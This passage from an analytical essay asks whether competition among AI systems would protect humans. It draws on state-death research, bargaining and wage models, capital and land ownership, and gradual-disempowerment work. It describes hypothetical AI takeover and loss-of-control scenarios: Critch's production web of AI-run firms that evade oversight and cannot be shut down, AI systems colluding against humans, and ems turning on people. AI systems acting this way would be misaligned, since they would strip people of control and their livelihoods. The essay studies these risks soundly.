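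The treaty guaranteeing Belgium's neutrality held for 75 years, until Germany invaded in August 1914. The German chancellor complained that Britain was going to war over "a scrap of paper". Britain did go to war, but it also had strong reasons of its own for keeping Germany away from the Channel ports. Germany occupied almost all of Belgium for four years, and Belgium regained its independence when Germany lost. The treaty didn't prevent the invasion, but Britain, a powerful guarantor whose own interests favored an independent Belgium, helped reverse it.

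### Fazal's study of state death

Four cases can illustrate a pattern but can't show how common it is. The best evidence on that comes from the political scientist Tanisha Fazal, who studied the disappearance of states since 1816. She counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state, including through peaceful merger as well as conquest. For her data, she revised the list of states kept by the Correlates of War project, a long-running database on wars.

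Nearly half of the states that existed in 1816 no longer do. In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), Fazal writes that a state died every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, when there were about a third as many states as now. About a quarter of all states died violently in that period.

Tanisha Fazal's *State Death in the International System* (2004) found that buffer states, those caught between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states, after controlling for differences in power and alliances. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer and gain from it, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Because of this commitment problem, the buffer can suffer even if neither rival much wants its land. Fazal also found only a weak link between a state's power and its survival.

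Violent state death almost stopped after 1945. Fazal credits a norm against conquest, which the United States backed because it saw fights over territory as a major cause of war. She also mentions nuclear weapons, as well as trade, which gives countries access to each other's resources without invasion. The norm protects borders better than it protects self-government. When the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, it claimed no land but installed a government that suited it. Fazal counts the US occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths, although neither country's borders changed.

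The norm also depends on powerful states wanting to keep it. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Fazal has written that the norm, a pillar of the international order, is crumbling.

The main criticism of Fazal's argument is that territorial disputes, rather than buffer status, may cause state death. Valeriano and Benthuysen (2012), in *When States Die*, found that such disputes reliably predict state death. If buffer states also tend to have territorial disputes, Fazal could have mistaken the effect of the disputes for the effect of being a buffer.

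Douglas Lemke checked this in *How States Die* (2025) with a wider set of cases that includes "territorial contenders", groups that compete to control territory whether or not other governments recognise them as states. One chapter, *Political Geography and the Survival of States*, reports strong support for the buffer explanation and none for territorial disputes as a cause, and finds that buffers lose more of their wars. That strengthens Fazal's result, since a list limited to recognised states leaves out many of the weakest parties. According to a note from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), the norm after 1945 seems to have lowered the death rate of contenders even more than that of recognised states.

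### What helped some of them survive

Siam and Poland were both buffers between great powers, so their position doesn't explain why only Siam kept its independence. Poland's three neighbours could each annex adjoining land without upsetting the balance among them, so partition suited them better than leaving Poland whole. Britain and France also divided Siam's outer provinces, but they stopped where taking more would have removed the buffer between them. Rivalry among AI systems would protect humans in this way only if humans held something the systems would rather leave in neutral hands than share or divide, and ordinary land and money are easy to divide.

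Making conquest difficult helped the Native nations in 1763, though only for a while. Resistance also matters after a defeat. About half of the states eliminated by force since 1816 later re-emerged, and Fazal finds that nationalist resistance is an important predictor of which ones do. But a state can return only if its people are still there, and conquerors usually wanted to keep people they could tax and employ.

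African and Asian countries that had commercial treaties with Britain or France were more likely to lose their independence than Latin American and Middle Eastern countries that hosted British or French embassies and consulates. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Sindh and Punjab but never opened diplomatic missions there, and later conquered them. The embassies themselves may not have protected anyone, since European governments sent them to countries they already took seriously. Still, this evidence counts against Salib and Goldstein's hope in trade, unless the trade comes with legal standing that the stronger side accepts.

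Legal standing helped even small countries when the great powers extended it to them, as they did to the Belgians but not to the Sudanese. Humans start with standing in every legal system and AI systems have none, which is the reverse of the colonial situation. Humans' protection would depend on whether AI systems that no longer needed human courts kept treating humans as members of the legal order.

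### Where the analogy fails

The historical record looks too hopeful as a guide to AI because weaker peoples and states had decades to adapt. The Haudenosaunee had about 60 years between two empires, and Siam had more than 50 between its first big concession and its last. Siam's ministers had time to see what had happened in Burma and Vietnam, reform their provinces and send their king to Europe. If the balance among AI systems shifts within months, humans won't have time to learn from their early mistakes. The systems could also negotiate with each other much faster than states did.

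The gap in ability between humans and AI systems could also be far larger than the gap between weak and strong states. Polish diplomats understood what Frederick wanted, and Poland was not weak for lack of intelligence. Weaker states could buy the same rifles and hire the same lawyers as stronger ones, and hope to catch up. Humans might not be able to follow a negotiation between much more capable AI systems, let alone catch up with them.

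On the other hand, humans build and own AI systems. Siam could not retrain the French navy or shut it down, while OpenAI was able to shut down the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. A better parallel is a ruler who arms his own servants. The sultans of Egypt bought boys as slaves, trained them as elite soldiers called Mamluks, and came to depend on them. In 1250 the Mamluks killed the sultan and took over the country, which they ruled for more than 250 years. Legal ownership did not protect the sultans because they relied on the Mamluks to enforce it.

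Some AI systems might also be loyal to humans, whereas few colonisers were loyal to the people they colonised. But loyalty can be partial and hard to judge. Sir William Johnson, Britain's chief agent to the northern nations, lived among the Mohawks, had children with a Mohawk woman, and argued against Amherst's cuts to the gifts. The Mohawks were better off with him than with Amherst. However, he also acquired a large Mohawk estate for himself, and in 1768 he exceeded his instructions by obtaining from the Haudenosaunee a huge cession of land, much of which other nations lived or hunted on.

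## What would humans still have to bargain with?

The Haudenosaunee could bargain with two empires because they held land both needed. Humans living among rival AI systems would likewise need something the systems want and can't easily get elsewhere, and humans would have a stronger position if more than one system wanted it.

### How a deal gets divided

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash worked out how two rational parties of equal bargaining skill would divide the gains from a deal. Each party has an outside option, which is what it gets without a deal. Nash showed that only one division meets a few reasonable conditions, the one that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their outside options.

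Suppose an AI system and a human can make 100 together and nothing apart. If the AI system gets *x*, the product of their gains is *x* × (100 − *x*), which is largest at *x* = 50, so they split the money evenly. Now suppose the AI system can make 90 by itself. The product becomes (*x* − 90) × (100 − *x*), which is largest at *x* = 95, and the human gets 5. The human now adds only 10 to what the AI system can make alone, and they split that 10.

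Competition between AI systems can raise the price a human gets. Suppose a human owns a site worth 100 to each of two systems, and neither has a substitute for it. A single buyer would pay 50, but two buyers would bid against each other until the price was close to 100. If each system can build a substitute for 10, however, neither will bid more than 10. A single buyer would then pay 5, as in the second example. A second buyer would raise the price to 10, and more buyers would add nothing. If the two systems agree not to compete, the price falls back to 5. If one of them could seize the site at a cost of 3, it would pay at most 3, so the human's gains from competition depend on whether AI systems respect human property.

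### Labour and comparative advantage

Humans can currently bargain with their labour, which everybody needs. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that American workers' share of national income fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019. It estimates that the next steps in automation would raise average wages but lower labour's share further. The fall so far isn't clear evidence that machines are replacing people. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites the economist Matthew Rognlie's finding that much of the measured rise in capital's share came from housing and from companies charging higher markups.

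People who expect human work to keep its value often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The economics writer Noah Smith makes this case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion), and adds that new human tasks have so far appeared faster than machines have taken over old ones.

Suppose that in an hour a human can cook 2 meals or write 1 report, while an AI system using one computer and a kitchen robot can cook 10 meals or write 100 reports. The AI system gives up 10 reports for every meal it cooks, while the human gives up only half a report. If the human cooks and the AI system writes, they can produce more of both, and trading at any price between half a report and 10 reports per meal leaves both better off.

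But how much the human earns depends on the value of computer time. Suppose an hour of human cooking saves the AI system 12 minutes of computer time. If computer time is worth $100 an hour, the system will pay up to $20 for the human's hour. If new computers bring the value down to $1 an hour, it will pay up to 20 cents. The human still has a comparative advantage in cooking, and both sides still gain from the trade, but an hour's work no longer earns the human enough to buy dinner.

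*On comparative advantage and AGI* compares human workers to horses, which people still keep, mostly for fun, but in far smaller numbers than before the car. It argues that no economic law guarantees enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or that those jobs will pay enough. A reader of *AGI will not make labor worthless* added that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, not what anyone earns, and that about 20 percent of people in Africa are undernourished today.

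### Would wages be enough to live on?

Economists who have modelled full automation reach different answers, mostly because they make different assumptions about what will be scarce.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do any job, including physical and social work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He defines bottleneck work as work the economy needs more of to keep growing, such as producing energy or food. He calls the rest supplementary, perhaps including crafts and live entertainment. In his model, machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work. For both kinds of work, people earn at most the value of the computing power needed to do the same job, as with the cook above.

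Labour's share of income therefore falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second and that the economy might one day have enough computing power for 10<sup>54</sup> per second. Eight billion brains would then supply less than one part in 10<sup>26</sup> of that computing power.

Total wages, however, never fall below their level before AI. Restrepo argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If they could produce more there than they earn outside, the economy would be using them inefficiently, and competition would correct this. The argument holds only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo accepts that it fails if the zone also needs something like land, because the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for that land.

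That is the assumption that matters most to Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay published by the research organisation Epoch AI. He uses a standard formula for output:

output = *A* × *L<sup>a</sup>* × *K<sup>b</sup>* × *W<sup>c</sup>*, where *a* + *b* + *c* = 1

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour (human or AI), *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, and *W* is land or anything else that investment can't increase. Suppose *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.1, and that AI multiplies both labour and capital by 1,000. Because land is fixed, output rises only about 500-fold, and the wage for each unit of labour falls by half. *A* would have to double to restore it.

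Barnett expects technological progress to keep wages from falling for years, and perhaps even to raise them. But he thinks it can't do so forever, since growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10<sup>129</sup>, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In the past, wages couldn't stay below what a person needs to survive, because workers would starve and labour would become scarce again. With AI workers, the floor is the cost of running an AI system, which could be much lower. Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below human subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100, though these guesses are less well supported than his argument.

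Barnett does not conclude that people would starve, because they could live on dividends, welfare payments or charity. Restrepo notes in a footnote that even if land is scarce, wages and rents added together would still rise. In the example above, wages halve while landowners' income rises 500-fold.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank human tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines gradually move up the list. If the list never ends and there are enough very hard tasks, wages may rise forever. If the list ends because human brains have finite abilities, wages collapse when machines reach the end. They simulate machines reaching the end in 20 years and in five.

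Wages can also collapse before every task is automated. Automation lowers pay by pushing workers into the remaining tasks, while investment raises it by giving them more capital to work with. If automation gets too far ahead of investment, wages fall even though plenty of tasks still need people. Summarising the scenarios in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek notes that wages rise and then collapse before the last task is automated. Rising wages are therefore weak evidence that human labour will keep its value. In another scenario, with a long tail of difficult tasks, wages collapse and later recover.

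Restrepo's result conflicts less with this collapse than it seems to, because he compares wages after AI with wages in an economy that has no computing power. The workers in Korinek and Suh's model have already gained from years of investment in machines, and their pay is high because the machines still depend on their labor. Both models imply that workers lose this premium once machines can do all of their work.

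The same scarcity makes strikes effective. Restrepo argues that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but after full automation "we would not be missed", the idea behind the paper's title. People might still earn a living then, but they could no longer get much by threatening to stop work.

### What people want from people

Some work might keep its value because customers prefer a human. In the interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell discuss the "relational sector" as one candidate for lasting scarcity. It consists of work such as care or companionship, in which the relationship is part of what people pay for. Korinek and Suh find that if society reserves enough jobs for humans, such as those of judges and priests, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. Restrepo is less sure that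 people will prefer humans. He asks whether they would insist on a human therapist if they could consult, at any hour, an AI system that knew them perfectly and worked as well as the best therapists.

Even a strong preference for services from other humans mostly affects how humans share what they already have. Humanity would be like a country that trades with an economy of AI systems. Its citizens could all have jobs singing to each other and looking after each other's parents. But if AI-run companies supply the electricity, medicines and food, the country has to pay for these imports. The AI systems may have no use for its citizens' services, in which case it would have to export something else or live on income from foreign investments.

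Knowledge of what humans want has a similar limit. Companies that sell to people need it, and so does any AI system that cares about people. But people reveal much of it for free in what they buy and write, and Drexler noted in 2023 that language models could already predict what people would approve of. A person may remain the best judge of whether she is happy, but a company that only wants her money won't pay more for this knowledge than it expects to earn from her. If she has little to spend, her knowledge is worth little to that company.

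### The orangutan objection

The Foresight Institute hopes that AI systems will join a society built on voluntary trade, from which everybody gains. A critic replied that voluntary trade has been great for humans but not for orangutans, which climb trees much better than humans do yet play almost no part in the human economy. The critic expected AI systems to push humans aside in the same way, taking what they could within the rules. Humans might also agree to trades that harm them, because they make systematic mistakes. Reliably identifying which trades are good for people would already solve much of the problem of giving AI systems human values.

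The institute replies that people treat other species so badly because there are no institutions for dealing with them by consent. An orangutan can't sign a contract, sue a logging company or ask for better terms. Humans can do all of this, and they can set up rules with AI systems while they are still building them. They might also improve their own abilities. Even if AI systems outdo humans at everything, the systems could still gain by trading with humans.

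The last part of this reply runs into the cook's problem, because a gain from trade can be tiny. Suppose orangutans could sign contracts and people hired them to pick fruit. They would earn what it costs to pick fruit by machine, and they would still lose the forest if somebody else owned it. Peter McCluskey observed in 2022 on his blog, Bayesian Investor, that a better balance of power among humans doesn't help chimpanzees much. He gave cats as a more hopeful example, since they have trained people to feed them and take them to the vet. But people also cooperate to spay cats without giving them a say.

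The more useful part of the reply is that humans own property. An orangutan with an enforceable title to Borneo and an honest lawyer would be very rich, even if there were little or no demand for its labour.

### Humans as rich retirees

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes a society in which humans live on what they own. Its AI systems are ems (emulations), computer copies of particular human brains. Employers can copy a good worker a million times, so ems take over most jobs and the economy may double every few weeks. In an interview with MIT IDE (2016), a research group on the digital economy, Hanson said that all humans would quickly have to retire but would collectively be rich and get richer fast. The ems would earn barely enough to cover the cost of running them. He advised people to make sure they have assets or insurance before this happens.

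The economist Bryan Caplan agrees with Hanson that humans could live well on land, capital and robots, but worries about how long this would last. In a review of the book on Econlib (2016), he wrote that the ems would vastly outnumber the humans, who would hold most of the wealth and contribute nothing. Hanson's typical em thinks a thousand times faster than a human, so 25 years of its experience take about nine days, and about 40 such generations pass in a year. If each generation has a 1 percent chance of turning on the humans, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 33 percent. Caplan expects the risk to rise as ems grow apart from humans.

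Humans could also lose their bargaining position even if everyone respects their property. Suppose that humans own all of an economy's wealth, 10 units, and that their holdings grow by 5 percent a year. Total wealth grows by 30 percent a year, because AI systems and new companies build up wealth of their own. After 20 years, humans own 26.5 units out of about 1,900, so their share has fallen from 100 percent to about 1.4 percent.

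These humans are more than two and a half times as rich as before, and at constant prices they can buy that much more of anything a factory can make. But if land prices rise as fast as the economy, their wealth buys only 1.4 percent as much land as before. A small share also weakens their position in negotiations, since they can offer less than other owners.

Humans could avoid this decline by earning the full 30 percent and reinvesting it. If they spend 5 points of the 30 each year, their wealth grows by 25 percent, and after 20 years they still have about 46 percent of the total. But ordinary investors may not be able to match the economy's growth. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) points out that no index fund covers the whole economy. Most start-ups are largely closed to outside investors, and middlemen take a cut at every stage. A person whose pension fund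 owns a small share of a company has no control over what the company does, so the holding gives her income but very little to bargain with.

### Which humans own the capital?

"Humans own 10 units" doesn't specify which humans own them. In the past, even wealth concentrated among a few people tended to help workers, because new machines needed people to run them. As the number of machines per worker grew, workers became relatively scarce and their pay rose. Trammell argues in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that full automation would break this mechanism, because new machines would no longer need workers. Nearly all income would then go to the owners of capital, and those who started out richest and saved most would keep pulling further ahead.

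Trammell measures current inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in property, usually their own homes, and an ordinary house in Kansas City can't be used to make robots. Trammell thinks the income coefficient could reach 0.95. The highest on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

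Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, is more hopeful in *Life after work*. It argues that the world would become so rich that even small amounts of capital would pay for a comfortable retirement. It admits that people with almost no capital might starve, but considers this unlikely in rich democracies, which have spent a larger share of their income on welfare as they grew richer. The two essays are partly compatible, since a person could live comfortably in Trammell's very unequal world, but she would depend on a government that continued to tax the owners.

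Trammell expects such taxes to become harder to collect. If a country raises its tax on capital, owners can put their new investment elsewhere. They would have twice as much capital abroad as at home after about a decade if the return were 5 percent a year, and after one year if it were 100 percent. Factories that don't need workers can also go almost anywhere, perhaps even into space. He therefore wants all countries to apply a progressive tax on capital together, though he isn't confident that they will agree on one.

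Another proposal is to give everyone capital instead of income. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that a basic income funded by a capital tax could produce the same incomes as "universal basic capital", in which everyone owns a share. But the basic income would have to rise with total capital income, and capital owners would have a reason to lobby against that. This matters for bargaining because a government can let a payment shrink by doing nothing, but someone has to act to take away a person's share.

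### Land and energy

AI systems need land for their computers and energy to power them. Both are harder to replace than labour or machines, because investment can produce more machines but not more land. Barnett expects AI systems to push up the price of land until growing food becomes expensive, which would be a disaster for tenants and a windfall for landowners.

For now, though, the windfall is small. Trammell puts the share of world income that goes to owners of natural resources at about 5 percent, with few signs of a rise. That share might approach 100 percent once solar panels and robot factories cover the planet, but this could take a long time. Ownership is also uneven. Foreigners, for example, own about half of South Africa's natural resources.

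Land still has an advantage over other kinds of capital, because its share of income doesn't shrink just because others build more. In the example with 30 percent growth, the economy becomes 190 times as large in 20 years. If resource owners still receive 5 percent of its income, they earn 9.5 times what the whole economy earned at the start. Humans would keep that share if they rented out their land instead of selling it early to pay their bills. Land therefore seems likely to keep its value longest, and selling it while it is cheap would be a mistake.

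### Chips and electricity

Humans also control the supply of chips and electricity that every AI system needs. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips, and people operate the power stations. Cutting off the electricity would work at once, but halting chip production would work slowly because the chips already in data centres would last for years.

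A threat to cut the power is worth less if it also hurts the people who make it. Suppose an AI system and humans can share 100 units of benefit. If they fail to agree and humans cut the power, the AI system gets 0 and humans lose 20, because hospitals and banks run on the same computers. Nash's bargaining solution then gives humans 40 and the AI system 60. If humans come to rely on AI so much that they would lose 80 in a shutdown, they get only 10.

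If a second AI system could take over the hospitals and banks, humans might lose only 10 by cutting off the first, and their share would rise to 45. But if the two systems colluded, the second would refuse to take over, and humans' share would fall back to 10. The ability to switch systems is probably the most practical benefit that rivalry among AI systems could give humans, and it requires them to keep more than one supplier able to run each service they can't do without.

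Humans would have this leverage until AI systems could build and run chip factories and power stations without them. Control of the things that are slowest to build may matter most. Barnett notes that the world's computing power routinely doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be a huge job. Power grids are also slow to build, so humans may keep control of electricity longer than control of chips. But chips and power grids belong to particular companies and governments, and most people have no say in when to use them as leverage.

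Trammell suggests that power can also come from the ability to destroy things, and that this ability may stay widespread after most people have stopped being useful to the economy. AI might even spread it further, for example by helping more people make biological weapons. He hopes people can find a safe form of this power that gives everyone a say in the laws, but it is hard to imagine one. Threatening to release a virus would also give people little leverage over an AI system, which can't be infected by it.

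### Courts and legal authority

Humans can also offer legal recognition without giving up much. An AI system's earnings now belong to its owner, so a system that wanted to save money or run a business would gain a lot from a court that protected its property. At present, only human governments can provide that protection.

In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an interview with Salib, who co-wrote the AI rights proposal, Filan suggested that AI systems could rely on reputation instead of courts. His phone had recently been stolen in Britain, and he wouldn't go to court over it because that would cost more than the phone. He added that most everyday trade works without anyone suing. Salib agreed that reputation matters a lot, but said that communities that rely on it without law tend to be small and close-knit, with the same people dealing with each other repeatedly, while strangers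 making large deals need courts.

AI systems might need them less than human strangers do, because AI systems could deal with each other thousands of times a day and might be able to check each other's code. McCluskey also expects AI systems to stop relying on human employers if they become general-purpose agents, just as people today rarely worry about being rejected by hunter-gatherers. He wonders whether AI systems would become reluctant to sign contracts with a human who had once missed a deadline by five seconds.

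Human courts would be most valuable to AI systems early on, while the systems still trade mainly with people and can't enforce agreements among themselves. Barnett thinks people will be slow to trust AI systems with government and management, so humans should keep making some of these decisions for a while. But once AI systems have secure property rights, they have little reason to offer humans anything more in return unless humans can take those rights back. Humans can do that only while the police, the banks and the people who run the computers still carry out the orders of human courts.

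## Could competition sideline humans without any AI attacking them?

Humans could lose their share even if the courts keep working, AI systems honour their contracts, and no group of AI systems plots against people. This happens in the toy world when rising prices for land and energy make humans sell their 10 units bit by bit. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. For example, if every builder in a town switches to building data centres because the work pays better, residents can't get their roofs repaired, even though nobody set out to stop them.

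### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) contains the best-known story of this kind. Competing software companies sell a management assistant that analyzes a company's cash flow and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the program can direct their staff without them. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so they switch too, and some companies replace even their chief executive.

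The automated companies then start to prefer each other as partners because they negotiate faster. Firms in materials, construction, property and utilities join factories whose robots can make almost anything, until the group can run without buying anything from outside. Critch calls this group the production web. One member develops software that does engineering, including improvements to the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

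Hardly anyone complains at this stage, because goods are plentiful and cheap. Competition regulators look for harm to consumers and find none. The companies stop using banks, which are too slow, and pay each other in digital currencies, so officials can't follow the money. Each company roughly aims to maximise production in its industry, but its real goals are whatever its software picked up in training. Directors can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone agrees something has gone wrong, people depend on these companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

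In another version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract more companies and grow faster, so stricter countries give way or fall behind. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, whoever is in front leads and the distracted walker hurries to catch up, so the group still eats at the same place. Likewise, fixing or closing one company wouldn't stop the production web, because a competitor would take its place.

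Competition alone wouldn't produce this ending, though. People who own farmland don't have to sell it, and a government that enforces its pollution laws can protect the air. If the companies defend their factories against that government, the story becomes the kind of takeover that Critch wanted to leave out.

The earlier steps also have a gap, because a company that faithfully serves its shareholders could automate as fully and trade as fast as any other. Competition pushes a company away from its owners' wishes only where following them makes it less competitive, for example if the directors want two days to understand each deal before they sign it.

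### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a more general account that doesn't depend on such an ending. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These institutions also need people to run, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may matter more, and that we overlook it because it has always been there.

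Companies make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people earn their money by working. Their spending accounts for about 70 percent of US output. If AI does the work, people have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what people want. Employers also stop training people for jobs they expect to automate, which brings automation closer. Regulation adds to the pressure to automate, because employers must pay workers at least the minimum wage and owe taxes on that pay, but owe neither for software.

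Culture has depended on people to spread ideas, so an idea that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had thousands of members in the nineteenth century and have almost none now. If AI systems write, recommend and repeat most of what circulates, an idea could spread even if it ruined its human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues give a harmless example. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody character called Sydney. Users posted these conversations online, and the posts ended up in later models' training data. Models from other companies can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney spread partly because models reproduce it so easily.

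Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, calculates when being needed stops protecting people. Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, so people need only a quarter of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. If people get that quarter, AI systems keep 75 percent. That is a good deal for AI systems that could produce only 60 percent of their full output without human help. If they could produce 80 percent, they would do better alone, and a deal that keeps people that well off would need another basis, such as AI systems caring about people or people being able to make them worse off. The quarter must also be enough to keep human workers and institutions going. In Mohseni's model, this threshold depends on how well AI can manage without people, and making AI more productive overall doesn't move it.

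### A government that can do without its citizens

Governments need people to pay taxes, fight wars and run offices. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence did much to make states more responsive to their subjects.

Suppose a government collects 100 a year, 85 of it from taxes on people's work and spending. It could save 10 by closing schools and ignoring an election result. But people would respond by striking, emigrating or working less, and the tax they pay would fall by a fifth, or 17. Even a government that cared only about money would keep the schools open. Now suppose that AI-run companies come to pay most of the tax. The government collects 300, only 30 of it from people. Closing the schools would still save 10, but losing a fifth of people's tax would now cost only 6, so a government that cared only about money would close them.

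Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, which limits what a government dares to do. In December 1989 the Romanian army stopped defending Nicolae Ceaușescu against protesters, and he fled the capital the same day. Automated weapons would be less likely than soldiers to change sides, and AI systems reading everyone's messages might find the organisers of a protest before it began. Elections could continue, but politicians would lose less by ignoring them. The law might also become too complicated for anyone to use without an AI system.

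Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison but claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which provide generous public services but don't let citizens vote out their rulers. A government that doesn't need its citizens may still treat them well, as Minsky's computers might, but they can't force it to.

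Oil wealth doesn't always undermine democracy. Norway has lived partly on oil for half a century and remains a democracy, probably because it already was one when it found the oil. This suggests that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. But Norway still needs its people to work, so it doesn't show whether those institutions would last in a country that didn't.

The comparison with oil also holds only if the government can collect the money. European governments tax labour more heavily than capital, and *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models what automation would do to their budgets. In its main scenario, the economy produces 12 percent more, yet deficits rise because income moves to lightly taxed capital. Deficits rise further if foreigners own the new machines. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* adds that a tax on robots reaches machines inside the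 country but misses the profits that a foreign AI company books abroad, though a levy on digital services could reach them. A country without its own AI companies might therefore still need its citizens but be less able to pay for their schools and pensions. Governments are more likely to be able to ignore their citizens in countries where the AI companies are based.

### How one loss leads to another

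People might try to use one institution to fix problems in another. Suppose workers lose their wages and the state gives everyone an income from taxes on AI companies. People can eat, but they now depend on payments from a state that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, since the state gains economic power over the people who had hoped it would protect them.

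David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that if a state payment is everyone's only income, the way to get ahead is to campaign for bigger payments to one's own group. He also worries that people will come to see supporting a human as irresponsible when the same resources could run millions of virtual beings who seem more deserving.

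Companies can use their money to influence both law and opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the process starts with culture, because people get the values they govern with from it. A distorted culture would then produce bad politics and weak regulation, which would let AI spread faster and distort the culture more. As its main evidence, the paper claims that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and changed election results. Researchers still dispute how much the algorithms contributed, so this feedback loop is a plausible risk, but the evidence for its first step is weak.

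Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, look for something similar in individual conversations with the chatbot Claude. They found patterns of use that undermined people's autonomy, and the potential for this seems to be rising. They distinguish this from the loss of influence over whole institutions that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which would be more permanent. They treat deferring to a chatbot as harmful only if it leaves someone with, for example, a distorted picture of reality or values that aren't really her own.

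### Why more rivals could make this worse

A balance of power requires rivals that keep up with each other. If looking after people slows a company or a country down, the rivalry that prevents any one of them from dominating also puts those that look after people at a disadvantage.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this for companies. A company that replaces a worker with AI keeps all the savings, but the worker then spends less, and every company in the market shares that loss.

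Suppose a worker costs 100, AI does the same job for 30, and each laid-off worker spends 35 less in the market. Suppose also that each further job is harder to automate, adding a cost of 35 for the job that brings a company to 35 percent automation, 36 at 36 percent, and so on. Replacing a worker saves 70 before this added cost. A company with no competitors bears the whole 35 loss in spending, which leaves a gain of 35, so it stops at 35 percent automation. One of ten companies bears only 3.5 of the loss from each of its layoffs, which leaves a gain of 66.5, so it continues to 66.5 percent.

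| Companies in the market | Jobs automated | Owners' gain per original job | Fall in workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 6.1 | 25% |
| 2 | 53% | 4.6 | 37% |
| 10 | 67% | 1.2 | 47% |
| Very many | 70% | 0 | 49% |

When very many companies compete, workers lose about half their income and owners gain nothing. Each company can see this coming but still does better by automating, whatever the others do. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that neither a basic income nor a tax on capital income changes this choice, but a tax on each automated task does.

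In this model, owners want to keep more workers only because their companies sell to people. In the production web, companies sell mostly to each other, so they would lose hardly any customers through layoffs. In this example, all of them would then automate 70 percent of jobs, which would also be the best result for their owners.

Mohseni considers the same pressure among AI systems. Suppose one kind spends some of its income on people and grows by 25 percent a year, while another reinvests everything and grows by 30 percent. The first kind falls further behind every year. Mohseni concludes that AI systems will go on caring about people only if somebody reliably penalises those that don't, whether developers who retire them or customers who leave. The penalty needn't be huge; in this example, closing down about 4 percent of the second kind each year would keep the two level. But a balance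 among independent AI systems doesn't by itself provide anyone to impose the penalty.

Countries face a similar problem, but they have no government above them to impose the penalty. If one slows automation to keep its citizens employed and its rival does not, the rival may end up with more factories and a stronger army.

### How strong would the competition have to be?

Even if a company that spends money on people grows only 25 percent a year, it will be about 87 times as large after 20 years. It loses share but doesn't disappear, and people could live very well on what it gives them. Competition would have to be harsher to eliminate it, for instance if companies with slightly higher costs couldn't sell anything, or if faster-growing rivals bid up the price of the land and electricity it needs.

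Competition in real markets is often less harsh than in Critch's stories. A reader who called his post one of the most important on AI risk still objected that the stories assume a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against a company that drops its human staff.

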